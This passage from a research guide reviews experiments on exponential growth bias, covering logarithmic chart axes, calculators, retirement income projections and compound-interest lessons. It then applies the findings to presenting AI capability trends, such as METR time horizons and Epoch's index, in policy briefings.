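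*Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale* (Robinson, 2022) describes the other two tasks. When participants drew the continuation of a fast-growing trend by hand, they drew it too low on the linear axis and did better on the logarithmic one. But their numerical estimates of large values were less accurate on the logarithmic axis than on the linear one.

It is hard to tell how much readers' training matters. The economist Irving Fisher promoted the logarithmic axis in 1917 with the claim that "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Ecologists should be accustomed to it, since *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) found at least one logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. But many of the nearly 1,000 ecologists who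 answered the paper's survey had misconceptions about logarithms.

But the misconceptions that Robinson and colleagues describe from this survey concern charts with two logarithmic axes. A straight line on such a chart shows a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, rather than exponential growth. The survey is good evidence that scientific training does not guarantee that someone will read a chart correctly, but weaker evidence about how people read charts with dates on an ordinary horizontal axis.

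Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their participants before the task, which may have helped. Romano and colleagues also gave a short explanation, modelled on those in the *New York Times*, but most of their participants still misread the chart. An explanation in words may not be enough if the labels are far apart.

In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked online workers to forecast coronavirus cases up to ten days ahead. In one experiment, 266 workers used real data, and in the other, 403 used data from an invented exponential outbreak. Average errors were larger on the logarithmic axis in both experiments, even though forecasting is the task it should help with. However, the tests they planned in advance found no significant difference, and they changed the analysis because extreme answers had distorted it.

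The experiments also measured errors in numbers of cases, which are as lopsided as percentage errors. An axis that leads to more overestimates can therefore look worse even if its errors, measured in doublings, are no larger. The logarithmic axis made overestimates more common with the real data and less common with the invented data. Whichever axis people saw, 77% of forecasts in the first experiment and 72% in the second were too low.

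### Effects on worry and support for policies

A logarithmic line rises more gently than a linear one late in an outbreak, so it might make people less worried. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, an earlier version of Ryan and Evers's paper, reports that people who saw the logarithmic axis considered Covid-19 less dangerous and were less supportive of policies against it. Education reduced but did not remove these effects. By contrast, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement.

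Romano and colleagues found that people who saw the logarithmic axis were less worried about the health crisis, although they forecast more deaths. They also more strongly supported closing businesses but wanted to reopen them sooner.

None of these differences was significant at the 5% level until Romano and colleagues adjusted for other variables, including how well people had understood the chart and what they had forecast. The axis had itself changed those answers, so adjusting for them can create a difference that the axis did not cause. The unadjusted comparison is more reliable here, and it gives little reason to think that the axis changes policy views.

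A briefer therefore cannot count on either axis to make an audience calmer or more concerned, so that is a poor reason to choose one. The choice of axis has much larger and better-established effects on how accurately people read the chart.

### A procedure for the chart in a briefing

These steps combine the experimental results with some inferences. None of the experiments used charts of AI progress or tested policymakers.

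1. **Write down the question that the audience should be able to answer.** Use a linear axis for questions about amounts, such as how large something is or how much it rose last year. Use a logarithmic axis to show whether growth has been steady or whether two series are growing at the same rate. For a long AI trend this will often mean a logarithmic axis, because the early values would be invisible on a linear one.

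2. **Fit a linear axis to the data.** If its maximum is far above the latest value, recent growth will look negligible, as it did to the participants in Hutzler and colleagues' experiment. When the chart has to include a much larger series as well, a logarithmic axis is safer.

3. **Label the values between the powers of ten.** On a chart of time horizons, the labels could be 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours, 8 hours and 16 hours. Each step then represents one doubling, and someone who reads between two labels as if the axis were linear will be at most 6% too high. Gridlines at the labels make values easier to find. No experiment has tested labels at every doubling, though denser labels formed part of the Vilnius explanation.

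4. **Write ordinary values on the axis, not their logarithms.** Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales*, a guide from a website about misleading uses of data, warns that readers who miss the word "log" in the title will misunderstand such an axis completely. In *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), Menge and colleagues likewise expected labels such as −1, 0 and 1 to mislead people more than 0.1, 1 and 10.

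5. **Read one value aloud in plain units.** The briefer might point to a dot and say: "This model's time horizon is 2 hours, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. The next label up is 4 hours, twice as long." The audience then hears what a point means and how the axis works. This is cheap, but its benefit is an inference from the Vilnius slides.

6. **State any forecast as a number.** People who extended the lines themselves made large errors on both axes. Give the doubling time, the date and the calculated value, and show the uncertainty on the chart, because a straight line makes it tempting to assume that growth will simply continue.

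7. **State important ratios in words.** A logarithmic axis should in theory make ratios easy to see, but in *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) people estimated them less accurately from a logarithmic chart than from two alternative designs, one of which split the data into panels. "Eight times as long as two years ago" saves the audience from having to estimate.

8. **Show both versions when the decision depends on both the growth rate and the amount.** An official deciding when to review a policy may need to know whether growth has been steady and also how much the latest doubling added. Show the logarithmic chart first, announce the change of axis, and then show the same data and dates on a linear one. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear chart or at least both versions, but they decided against testing the two together so that they could keep their groups large. If there is room for only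 one chart, use the logarithmic axis for the trend and print the first, middle and latest values beside it in plain units.

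## Calculators and ready-made projections

People who extend a growth curve by eye make large errors on both linear and logarithmic axes. A calculator gives them the correct value but doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. An official who types a growth rate into a spreadsheet and copies down the result may misjudge the next trend as badly as before. To find out whether users have learned anything from a tool, researchers have to test them again without it.

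The correct number may be enough for a single briefing, but someone still has to know what to calculate, and many people don't.

### Calculating the wrong thing

Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, asked 354 American adults what $30,000 in savings would grow to with compound interest, and what a $30,000 car would cost after years of inflation. They first answered without help, then answered the 30-year questions again with an online scientific calculator. The table gives the median answers, with the error, measured in doublings, in brackets. Over 30 years, an amount doubles 2.1 times at 5% and 4.1 times at 10%.

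| Question | Correct answer | Median without calculator | Median with calculator | Share correct with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at 5% | $129,658 | $81,500 (−0.7) | $124,242 (−0.1) | 36.2% |
| Car price at 5% | $129,658 | $75,000 (−0.8) | $88,214 (−0.6) | 28.5% |
| Savings at 10% | $523,482 | $125,000 (−2.1) | $300,000 (−0.8) | 38.7% |
| Car price at 10% | $523,482 | $120,000 (−2.1) | $150,000 (−1.8) | 30.5% |

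More than half of the participants (188 of 354) got none of the four calculator questions right. Their median answer with the calculator was exactly the linear one. For the car at 10%, that means adding $3,000 thirty times to reach $120,000, and a calculator does that addition correctly. As Cordes and colleagues point out, a pocket calculator can overcome arithmetic problems but not conceptual ones. Some participants may also not have bothered to use it, since Foltice paid everyone $8 regardless of how well they did.

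The calculator helped more with savings than with car prices, although the arithmetic is identical. People may be more used to the idea that savings compound. If so, an audience that can calculate interest correctly may still project AI trends by adding a fixed amount each period instead of compounding.

### Projections in the internal mail

An employer can avoid the problem by doing the calculation for its staff. *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2013) reports a test of this on 16,881 employees of the University of Minnesota. Nearly all of them already had a compulsory retirement plan, and about a quarter also paid into a voluntary one. The researchers randomly assigned whole departments to four groups, so that colleagues would not see brochures meant for another group.

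The planning group received general advice and instructions for joining the voluntary plan or changing contributions. The balance group also saw how much various extra contributions would add to their savings by retirement, based on their age. The income group saw all this and the yearly income that the extra savings would buy. The control group received nothing.

| Group | Extra yearly contributions compared with the control group | Statistically significant? |
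|---|---|---|
| Planning | $36 | No |
| Balance | $60 | No |
| Income | $85 | Yes |

These figures come from Goda, Manchester and Sojourner's *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?* (2013), a shorter account of the experiment. Within about six months, 5.3% of the income group had changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of the control group. The published article, Goda, Manchester and Sojourner's *What will my account really be worth?* (2014), puts the $85 at 3.6% of the average contribution, or 0.15% of the average salary.

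Among employees who made a change, those in the income group raised their contributions by about $1,150 a year more than those in the control group. But the brochure affected who made a change, so these two sets of people may have differed in other ways. Only the $85 figure is a fair comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

The projections may explain little of the $85 increase. The income group did not differ significantly from the planning group, whose brochure contained no projections, so the reminder and the instructions could account for much of the increase. The six-month follow-up also does not show that anyone remembered what they had read, because a higher contribution continues until the employee changes it, even if they forget why they chose it.

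### Saving more without estimating better

The experiment measured contributions, not estimates of compound growth, and a more accurate estimate can lead people to save more or less. An employee who learns that her savings will grow faster than she thought can save less and still reach the same retirement income. But each dollar she saves will also be worth more in retirement, which is a reason to save more.

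The researchers surveyed employees afterwards, and about 22% replied. Those in the income group felt better informed about retirement planning and more certain of their retirement income than the control group. They did not report a better understanding of how saving now affects income later, possibly because most people in every group already rated their understanding highly.

In *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?*, a summary of the experiment, Goda suggests that people on average overestimate the retirement income their saving will produce. If so, some employees may have saved more because the projection was lower than they had expected. They could still have had exponential growth bias, since someone can underestimate how fast a balance grows and also overestimate the yearly income it will buy.

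*Are Retirement Planning Tools Substitutes or Complements* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial that gave US federal employees one of two retirement calculators. Both calculated how much income a person would want in retirement. One also projected the income from their savings, showed the gap, and let them try out different contributions. This version raised contributions by an average of $174 a year, or 2.3%. Because both groups had a calculator, simply having one cannot explain the difference. The effect did not differ significantly with the strength of people's exponential growth bias. If the tool worked mainly by correcting the bias, people with more of it should have responded more. They may have responded instead to seeing a gap between the income they wanted and the income they could expect.

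### What the assumptions did

Every projection in the Minnesota brochures depended on an assumed investment return, retirement age and set of example contributions. The researchers randomly varied all three. The return was 3%, 5% or 7% a year, and the retirement age was 65 or 67. The example contributions went up to either $250 or $500 per two-week pay period.

The projected balance depends heavily on the assumed return. For a 35-year-old who contributes $100 every two weeks until 65, it is about $125,000 at 3%, $177,000 at 5% and $254,000 at 7%. The printed amounts also ignored inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the $254,000 would buy what about $105,000 buys today.

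Yet the example contributions had the clearest effect on saving. Employees who saw the higher examples raised their contributions by $104 a year more than those who saw the lower ones, a larger effect than the full brochure's $85. The bars on the chart were the same height in both versions, and only the printed amounts differed. Few people copied an example exactly, so the larger numbers seem to have made higher saving look more normal without setting a precise target.

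A higher assumed retirement age also led to larger contributions. That is hard to justify, because someone who works longer has more time to save and needs to save less each year. Goda and colleagues found no effect of the assumed investment return in the 2013 version, but the abstract of the 2014 article lists it among the assumptions that had a significant impact.

These effects do not seem to have come from changing what employees believed, since their average expectations about retirement age and investment returns were no different from the control group's. However, the income group became more certain of both expectations, although the brochure gave no evidence for either and warned readers not to rely on its assumptions. A briefer could easily miss this form of overreaction, because average forecasts would be the same before and after a briefing.

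### Students who know the formula

The strongest evidence that calculation might improve intuition comes from studies of students. For *In Equations We Trust?*, Foltice and Langer (2017) had university students in Germany answer some questions with a calculator and others without one. Those who could calculate compound growth correctly with the calculator also made better estimates without it, for both savings and loans. The researchers later found similar results with students in Los Angeles.

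The American adults in Foltice's study showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer that assumes linear growth, the median savings estimate without a calculator was 0.30 among people who had got at least one calculator question right and 1.00 among the rest.

This does not show that learning the formula causes better estimates. People who are good with numbers are more likely to know the formula and would probably estimate better even without it. The link Foltice found remained after he adjusted for education and self-rated maths ability, but self-ratings are a crude measure. The evidence that better estimates lead to better decisions is weaker still. Stango and Zinman found that households with more exponential growth bias borrow more and save less, but that is also a correlation. To establish a causal link, researchers would have to teach the formula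 to a randomly chosen group and then follow the decisions of everyone in the experiment.

Knowing a formula can also lead to errors. In Foltice and Langer's working paper *In Equations We Trust?* (2016), some students who knew the savings formula applied a version of it to debt and gave answers well above the original loan. Suppose someone borrows $20,000 at 6% interest and repays $2,000 at the end of each year. After ten years, they owe about $9,500. The savings formula ignores the repayments and gives $35,800.

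Putting an AI benchmark score into a doubling formula would be an equivalent mistake. The error is easy to spot if the result is 160%, but a projected rise from 20% to 80% is just as unjustified, even though it looks plausible.

### Letting users set the growth rate

A tool might teach people more if they can change the growth rate and see the result. After the first round of questions, Foltice gave about half of his participants a spreadsheet where they could enter any interest rate and a period of up to 50 years, and see charts of the result. The others learned the formula. Each lesson took five to ten minutes.

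Participants then answered the 30-year questions again, first with their tools closed and then with them open. With the tools open, 68.0% of answers were correct in the spreadsheet group, where the spreadsheet did all the compounding, compared with 60.5% in the formula group.

The results with the tools closed are harder to interpret. For savings, the spreadsheet group's median answer was still close to linear, at 0.79 on Foltice's scale, and the formula group's 0.64 was not significantly better. For car prices, the median answer in both groups was correct, and answers were slightly too high on average. People who had understood compounding should have improved about equally on both subjects, because the calculations were the same. Some may instead have been recalling recent numbers.

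Foltice also had no group that answered twice without a lesson, so practice alone could explain some of the gain. He did not retest participants later. An epidemic simulator with an adjustable growth rate offers similar practice on a subject closer to public policy, but no experiment appears to have compared people's unaided estimates before and after using such a simulator.

### Why people leave the calculator alone

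A tool cannot help people who think they don't need it. In *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), Levy and Tasoff report a laboratory experiment in which participants were overconfident both about their answers to compound-growth questions and about their ability to answer such questions with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff conclude that people with the bias want too little help, which would explain why the market for financial advice and software has not solved the problem. Similarly, when Cordes and colleagues offered participants help with the arithmetic, those who needed it most were hardly more willing than others to pay for it.

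Procrastination is another obstacle. Among the Minnesota employees who answered the survey, the income brochure had less effect on those who said they put off thinking about retirement saving, and more on those who said they followed through on plans. Financial knowledge made no clear difference to the brochure's effect, but the online tool for federal employees worked better for people with more financial knowledge. One possible reason is that people could read the answer in the brochure but had to explore the online tool to find it, though the two workforces may also have differed in other ways.

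A briefer should therefore print the calculator's result in the briefing, because officials may not follow a link. The briefer can still include the link for anyone who wants to change an assumption.

### Interactive models of AI progress

Some online models already let anyone change the assumptions behind AI projections. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has an interactive model of how AI capabilities might develop. One setting determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Epoch AI's GATE model connects investment in computing power with automation and economic growth, and users can change assumptions such as how much computing power it would take to automate all work.

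A much simpler calculation shows how strongly one such setting can affect the result. Suppose the time horizon is 2 hours and the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the time needed for n doublings is

T = 6 · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months

When q is 1, every doubling takes six months, so T is 6n. The table shows the time to reach 64 hours, after five doublings, and 2,048 hours (roughly a working year), after ten.

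| Each doubling takes | q | Time to 64 hours | Time to 2,048 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 0.9 | 25 months | 39 months |
| The same time | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 1.1 | 37 months | 96 months |

These three paths would be hard to tell apart with a year of data. They reach the second doubling little more than a month apart, but the fastest reaches the tenth nearly five years before the slowest. With q at 0.9, the formula gives an infinite time horizon after 60 months, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into five years. A user who sees only a steep curve on a screen may mistake this property of the formula for a forecast.

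No published experiment appears to have tested whether using either public model improves people's judgement of AI trends. The models might help users see which assumptions matter, or they might make users more confident in the default projections.

### Defaults, decimals and constant growth

Default values are the most obvious danger, because a user who leaves them unchanged may take the result as the developers' forecast. The Minnesota experiment suggests that even arbitrary example values can affect decisions. A briefer can ask officials to write down their own estimate of the growth rate before they see the default, then enter both and compare the results.

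Calculators also make uncertain results look precise. A 2-hour time horizon that doubles every six months reaches 20.16 hours after 20 months, and many calculators display the decimals. The starting value alone may be uncertain by several doublings, as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Goda and colleagues rounded their balances to the nearest $1,000 to avoid false precision, but $254,000 still looks certain to a reader who doesn't know that a 3% return would have halved it. Showing results for a low and a high growth rate side by side tells readers more than rounding does.

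Most simple calculators assume that growth continues at the same rate until the final date. Users who expect a slowdown can't include it in the calculation, so their forecasts look like mistakes. A better calculator for AI trends would let users enter a date at which growth slows or stops. An official who expects a plateau could then see how it changes the result and discuss why they chose that date.

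## Teaching compound growth, and how long the effect lasts

An official who has learned to judge compound growth can, without a calculator, make sense of a percentage that comes up in a meeting, if she remembers the method and thinks to use it. Teaching experiments have mostly tested whether people learned the method, usually within an hour of the lesson.

### The formula and the rule of 72

Lessons on compound growth teach a formula, a mental shortcut or both. Few people can use the formula in their heads. In Foltice's formula lesson, participants read that most people think linearly, and learned the formula and which calculator buttons to press. They then worked out what $30,000 becomes after 32 years at 8% interest ($352,112) and what a $30,000 car would cost after 32 years of 6% inflation ($193,602).

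The rule of 72 needs only one easy division, of 72 by the percentage growth rate. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli described it in 1494 without deriving it, according to Chance's *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*. The derivation starts from the exact doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + r). When r is small, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2. If R is the growth rate in per cent, this gives

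d ≈ 69.3 / R + 0.35

Multiplying both sides by R shows which number the rule ought to use:

R · d ≈ 69.3 + 0.35R

The right number therefore rises with the growth rate, from 69.7 at 1% to about 72 at 8%. Chance explains that 69.3 would be slightly more accurate than 72, but people prefer 72 because more whole numbers divide it. With continuous compounding, 69.3 is more accurate, but if a bank adds interest once a year, 72 is more accurate at rates above about 4%.

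The table shows where the rule fails. Its last column gives the growth that someone using the rule would expect over a period in which the quantity actually doubles four times, or grows 16-fold.

| Growth per period | Exact doubling time | Rule of 72 | Expected growth (correct: 16-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 periods | 72 periods | 14.6-fold |
| 8% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 16.0-fold |
| 12% | 6.1 | 6.0 | 16.9-fold |
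| 30% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 21.2-fold |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.44 | 26.9-fold |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 47.0-fold |

The derivation also suggests a better shortcut for fast growth, which is to divide 69 by the percentage and add a third of a period. This gives a doubling time of 1.71 periods at 50% growth and 1.02 periods at 100%. For a quantity that triples every year, it gives 8.1 months. The correct answer is 7.6 months, and the rule of 72 is much further off. Nobody appears to have tested whether people can remember and use this version.

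A more serious mistake is to use either shortcut where nothing compounds. Chance repeats advice from the statistician John Tukey that someone who works 10% harder than their competitors will know twice as much in seven years. The rule of 72 does give about seven years for growth of 10% a year. But someone who learns 10% more than a rival every year is still only 10% ahead after seven years. They would know twice as much only if the ratio between them grew by 10% every year, perhaps because knowledge makes further learning faster. Teaching people how to compound but not when to do it could replace underestimates with overestimates.

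### Measuring whether choices improve

Researchers usually judge a lesson on compound interest by exam questions or by whether people save more afterwards. Neither shows whether people make better choices. Someone who passes the exam may not use what she knows, and someone who saves little may prefer to have the money now. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, developed a measure that avoids both problems by describing the same payment in two ways.

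In one pair, the simple description was $18 in 72 days. The complex one was the amount $4.50 would grow to in 72 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, which is nearly the same. For each description, participants chose repeatedly between the later payment and various sums available within two days, which showed what earlier sum they considered equally good. Nobody told them that some of the offers were equivalent. Each person judged ten such pairs, with payments of $12 to $20 after 36 or 72 days, and had a good chance of being paid according to one of their choices.

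Suppose a participant considers $18 in 72 days worth $13 now, but values an investment that pays the same amount on the same day at $9. Her impatience affects both answers equally, so it cannot explain why they differ. The $4 gap, or 22% of the $18 payment, measures how badly she misjudges the investment.

If a lesson then leads her to believe the investment is worth $17, she will save more, and a study that counts higher saving as success will record an improvement. But her estimate is still off by $4, now too high instead of too low.

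The measure counts a gap in either direction as an error, so careless or inconsistent answers raise the average even if the person understands compounding perfectly. The change in the gap after a lesson is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

### The same lesson with and without practice

Ambuehl and colleagues based their lesson on a popular investment guide and presented it in a 12-minute video of narrated slides. They showed how $100 invested at 10% a year grows to almost $260 in ten years, about $60 more than with simple interest, and then taught the rule of 72 with five examples. They also quoted a remark about the power of compound interest attributed to Albert Einstein, told stories of small sums that grew into millions, and urged viewers to live frugally.

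In the first experiment, in 2014, participants only watched the video. In the second, in 2018, they watched it in three parts and solved practice problems after each one, with automatic feedback. One problem asked what $100 becomes after 32 years at 9%. Participants who chose $388 read that they had probably added $9 for each of the 32 years, and that interest also earns interest.

A later problem asked what $50 becomes after 27 years at 8% and divided the calculation into steps. Participants first found the doubling time (nine years), then the number of doublings (three), and then the amount ($400). They could not finish the lesson until they answered the last problems correctly.

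Control groups received a lesson of similar length on another investment topic, which included practice problems only in the second experiment. All participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main comparison included 215 people in the first experiment and 348 in the second.

| Measure | Video only: control → taught | Video with practice: control → taught |
|---|---|---|
| Compound-interest questions answered correctly, out of 5 | 1.96 → 3.41 | 1.85 → 3.45 |
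| Immediate value placed on an investment that pays $1 later | 59¢ → 73¢ | 60¢ → 75¢ |
| Average gap between the two descriptions, per $1 paid | 24¢ → 23¢ | 26¢ → 19¢ |

The lessons were equally successful by the two usual measures. In both experiments, test scores rose by about 1.5 questions, and participants' valuations rose by about 15 cents for each dollar that an investment would pay. But only the lesson with practice clearly improved choices, reducing the average gap by 28%. The small change after the video alone could easily be due to chance. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) kept this conclusion in the published version.

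In the control groups, about 60% of people undervalued the investments, while the others were roughly right or overvalued them. The video on its own raised low and high valuations alike. This reduced the errors of people who would have been too low but increased the errors of those who would have been too high, so the average error hardly changed. With practice and feedback as well, valuations rose only among people who would otherwise have been too low.

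Some doubt remains about how much the practice itself contributed. Ambuehl and colleagues ran the two experiments four years apart and did not randomly assign people between them. Participants in the second were five years older on average, had higher incomes, and spent longer on the study (an average of 75 minutes, compared with 62). Everyone who practised also received feedback, so the experiments cannot show which of the two mattered.

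Two other complications are less worrying. Nine people dropped out during the lesson with practice, compared with two in its control group, but that is too few to explain the whole improvement. People who had practised valued simply described payments 7 to 8 cents per dollar more, so the lesson may also have made them more patient. When Ambuehl and colleagues adjusted for this, the reduction in the gap was slightly larger, at about 32%.

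### How knowledge and choices came apart

In the first experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues also made two shorter versions of the video to find out why it had failed on its own. Both kept the opening explanation of compounding. One also kept the rule of 72 but left out the stirring quotations and stories, and the other kept the quotations and stories but left out the rule.

| Version of the video | Questions correct, out of 5 | Value of an investment that pays $1 | Average gap |
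|---|---|---|---|
| Control (another topic) | 1.96 | 59¢ | 24¢ |
| Explanation and rule of 72 | 3.23 | 63¢ | 22¢ |
| Explanation and rhetoric | 2.46 | 78¢ | 20¢ |
| Full version | 3.41 | 73¢ | 23¢ |

People who had learned the rule did well on the test but hardly changed their choices, even though the researchers had chosen periods of 36 and 72 days to make the rule easy to apply. They evidently knew a method that would have helped them and did not use it. They cannot have forgotten it, because they took the test after making their choices.

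The rhetoric, by contrast, taught viewers much less but raised their valuations at least as much as the full video did. Viewers seem to have acted on the idea that compound interest is impressive, without calculating anything. Researchers who measured only test scores and savings would have credited the full video with both effects and assumed that one had caused the other.

Oddly, only the version with rhetoric significantly reduced the average gap in the first experiment (p = 0.031). Ambuehl and colleagues attribute this to luck, because a general push upwards helps when most people start too low. That is plausible, though this version also included the worked example of compounding, which may have helped a little. The push would do harm in an audience that already expected too much growth.

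Like the rhetoric, a talk on AI that relied on astonishing curves and famous quotations might raise everyone's forecasts, including those that were already too high. The organisers would then see the higher average as proof that people had learned. This is an inference from choices about small sums of money, but it is a good reason to leave such material out of a lesson.

### A pension experiment in rural China

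Participants in these experiments could earn at most about $30. In *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (2020), the economist Changcheng Song reports a field experiment on a decision with much larger consequences, how much households in rural China pay into their pensions. Of the more than 1,000 households in the study, some were randomly chosen to learn about compound interest. Another group received a general explanation of the pension's benefits, and a control group received neither. Comparing the first two groups helps separate the effect of understanding compounding from the effect of hearing about pensions.

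Explaining compound interest raised pension contributions by roughly 40%. The effect was larger among people who underestimated compound interest than among those who overestimated it. This pattern contrasts with the effect of the American video without practice, and it suggests that the explanation did more than create general enthusiasm for saving. But if people who overestimated compound interest also contributed more, the lesson may have made their choices worse.

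The explanation only partly corrected people's misunderstanding. Using an economic model, Song estimates that correcting it completely would increase lifetime utility, a measure of how well off people are over their whole lives, by about 10%. This figure does not measure the benefit of the lesson itself.

Song's experiment is the best evidence that teaching compound growth can change an important decision, but it also shows why a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. Presenting earlier work on the project, Song (2012) also listed distrust of the government and a shortage of ready cash as possible reasons for low contributions. A farmer who distrusts the pension scheme may be right to contribute little, even if he understands compound interest well. Similarly, officials who distrust the measurements behind an AI trend may be right to do little about it, even if they understand exponential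 growth well.

### Who gains from a short tutorial

Foltice's data suggest that people who start with the least knowledge have the most to gain. The table covers participants who answered none of his calculator questions correctly before the tutorial, and shows their errors without a calculator. On his scale, 0 is a correct estimate, 1 is a linear estimate, and values above 1 are estimates even lower than linear.

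| Question | Average before → after | Median before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.22 → 0.34 | 1.00 → 0.74 |
| Car prices | 1.45 → 0.24 | 1.24 → 0.35 |

For savings, the average improved much more than the median, so some participants must have changed their answers a lot and others only a little. The averages also make the tutorial look more effective than it was, because answers that are too high score below zero and offset those that are too low. Among all participants, estimates of car prices ended up slightly too high on average, and an official who has only learned to guess high has not learned to calculate compound growth.

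These gains are also less certain than those in the experiments by Ambuehl and colleagues because there was no untaught comparison group. Earlier attempts to teach people out of the bias were mostly unsuccessful, which is another reason for caution.

### How long the effect lasts

The table shows the delay between the help people received and the last measurement in four of the experiments.

| Study | Help | What the researchers measured | Delay |
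|---|---|---|---|
| Ambuehl and colleagues | Video, with or without practice | Choices, then test questions | Same session, just over an hour in total |
| Foltice | Tutorial of 5 to 10 minutes | Estimates and calculations | Same session, about 38 minutes in total |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Two slides about a chart | Answers about the chart | Same sitting |
| Goda and colleagues | Retirement brochures | Pension contributions | About six months |

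None of these studies measured understanding even a day later. Pension contributions in Minnesota or China can stay higher after people have forgotten why they raised them, so they don't show that the understanding lasted. We therefore don't know whether a lesson on compound growth still improves people's judgement a week later.

Results from personal finance courses are weak evidence of how well a lesson devoted to compound growth would work, because a course may spend only a few minutes on the subject. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer in which the average course had only 9.7 hours of instruction, spread over many topics. They also mention a two-hour session for members of the US military that covered compound interest alongside investments, retirement concepts and two kinds of pension plan.

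Pooled results from such courses are also limited by what the studies measured. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, most studies of financial education measure whether behaviour changed, not whether decisions improved. A meta-analysis of those studies could show that people still save more after a year, but not that they still understand compound growth or ever did.

People who had just learned the rule of 72 failed to use it minutes later, so forgetting may not be the main difficulty. Reminding people to use the rule when they make a decision might help more than explaining it better. Until someone tests this, a briefer should assume that a lesson helps during the meeting and not count on it afterwards. If the decision comes a month later, the paper for the later meeting should restate the doubling time and the projected value.

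### A lesson for officials or researchers

No experiment has tested whether teaching compound growth to officials or AI researchers changes how they judge AI trends, so this outline is inferred from the financial studies.

Some people don't need a lesson in compound growth. Ambuehl and colleagues recruited online workers because pilot experiments had shown that most students at Stanford and Ohio State already calculated compound growth correctly. AI researchers probably do too, at least when they stop to calculate. One compounding question with a stated growth rate, asked before the lesson, will identify most of the people who need it.

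Five minutes should be enough to explain that each increase builds on the last one and to work through one example by finding the doubling time, counting the doublings and multiplying. Most of the remaining time should go to practice, because the video without practice did not clearly improve choices.

For example, a problem might ask how long an AI model's time horizon will be after 15 months if it starts at 3 hours and grows by 15% a month. Dividing 69 by 15 and adding a third of a month gives a doubling time of just under five months. Fifteen months is about three doublings, so the answer is about 24 hours. Feedback can then address the likely mistake behind each wrong answer.

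| Answer | Likely mistake | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Added 15% of 3 hours every month | Each month's increase is larger than the one before. |
| 12 hours | Stopped after two doublings | Fifteen months contain three periods of five months. |
| 18 hours | Multiplied by 2 × 3 | Three doublings multiply by 2 × 2 × 2, which is 8. |
| 48 hours | Counted one doubling too many | The first doubling takes 3 hours to 6 hours. |

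Some problems should have answers that are lower than participants expect. If a department trains 40 people every month, the total trained does not compound. A quantity that doubles every six months for a year and then stops growing is only four times as large after three years. If the right answer is always higher than expected, officials may learn to guess high, as some of Foltice's participants seem to have done.

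The problems should also cover more than one subject. Foltice's participants compounded savings more readily than car prices, so officials who practise only on AI may not recognise compounding in a budget or an epidemic. Mixing subjects might help, though the teaching experiments have not tested whether the skill carries over from one subject to another.

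## Preparing an AI trend for a briefing

In most experiments on exponential growth bias, participants knew the true growth rate, but nobody knows it for AI. Researchers disagree about how fast AI has improved, which measure of improvement to trust, and whether the curve will stay exponential. Doubling times and threshold dates make a known rate easier to compound, but they cannot settle these disagreements. The briefer therefore has to show how much the projection depends on the rate and what evidence would change the projection.

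### Current measurements

In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Measuring over a long period averages out the noise from individual models but includes years when companies trained models quite differently. A short period is more relevant to the near future but relies on few models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update, argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

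METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

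A second measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. The 130-day figure is reassuringly close to METR's 131 days, but it is not independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

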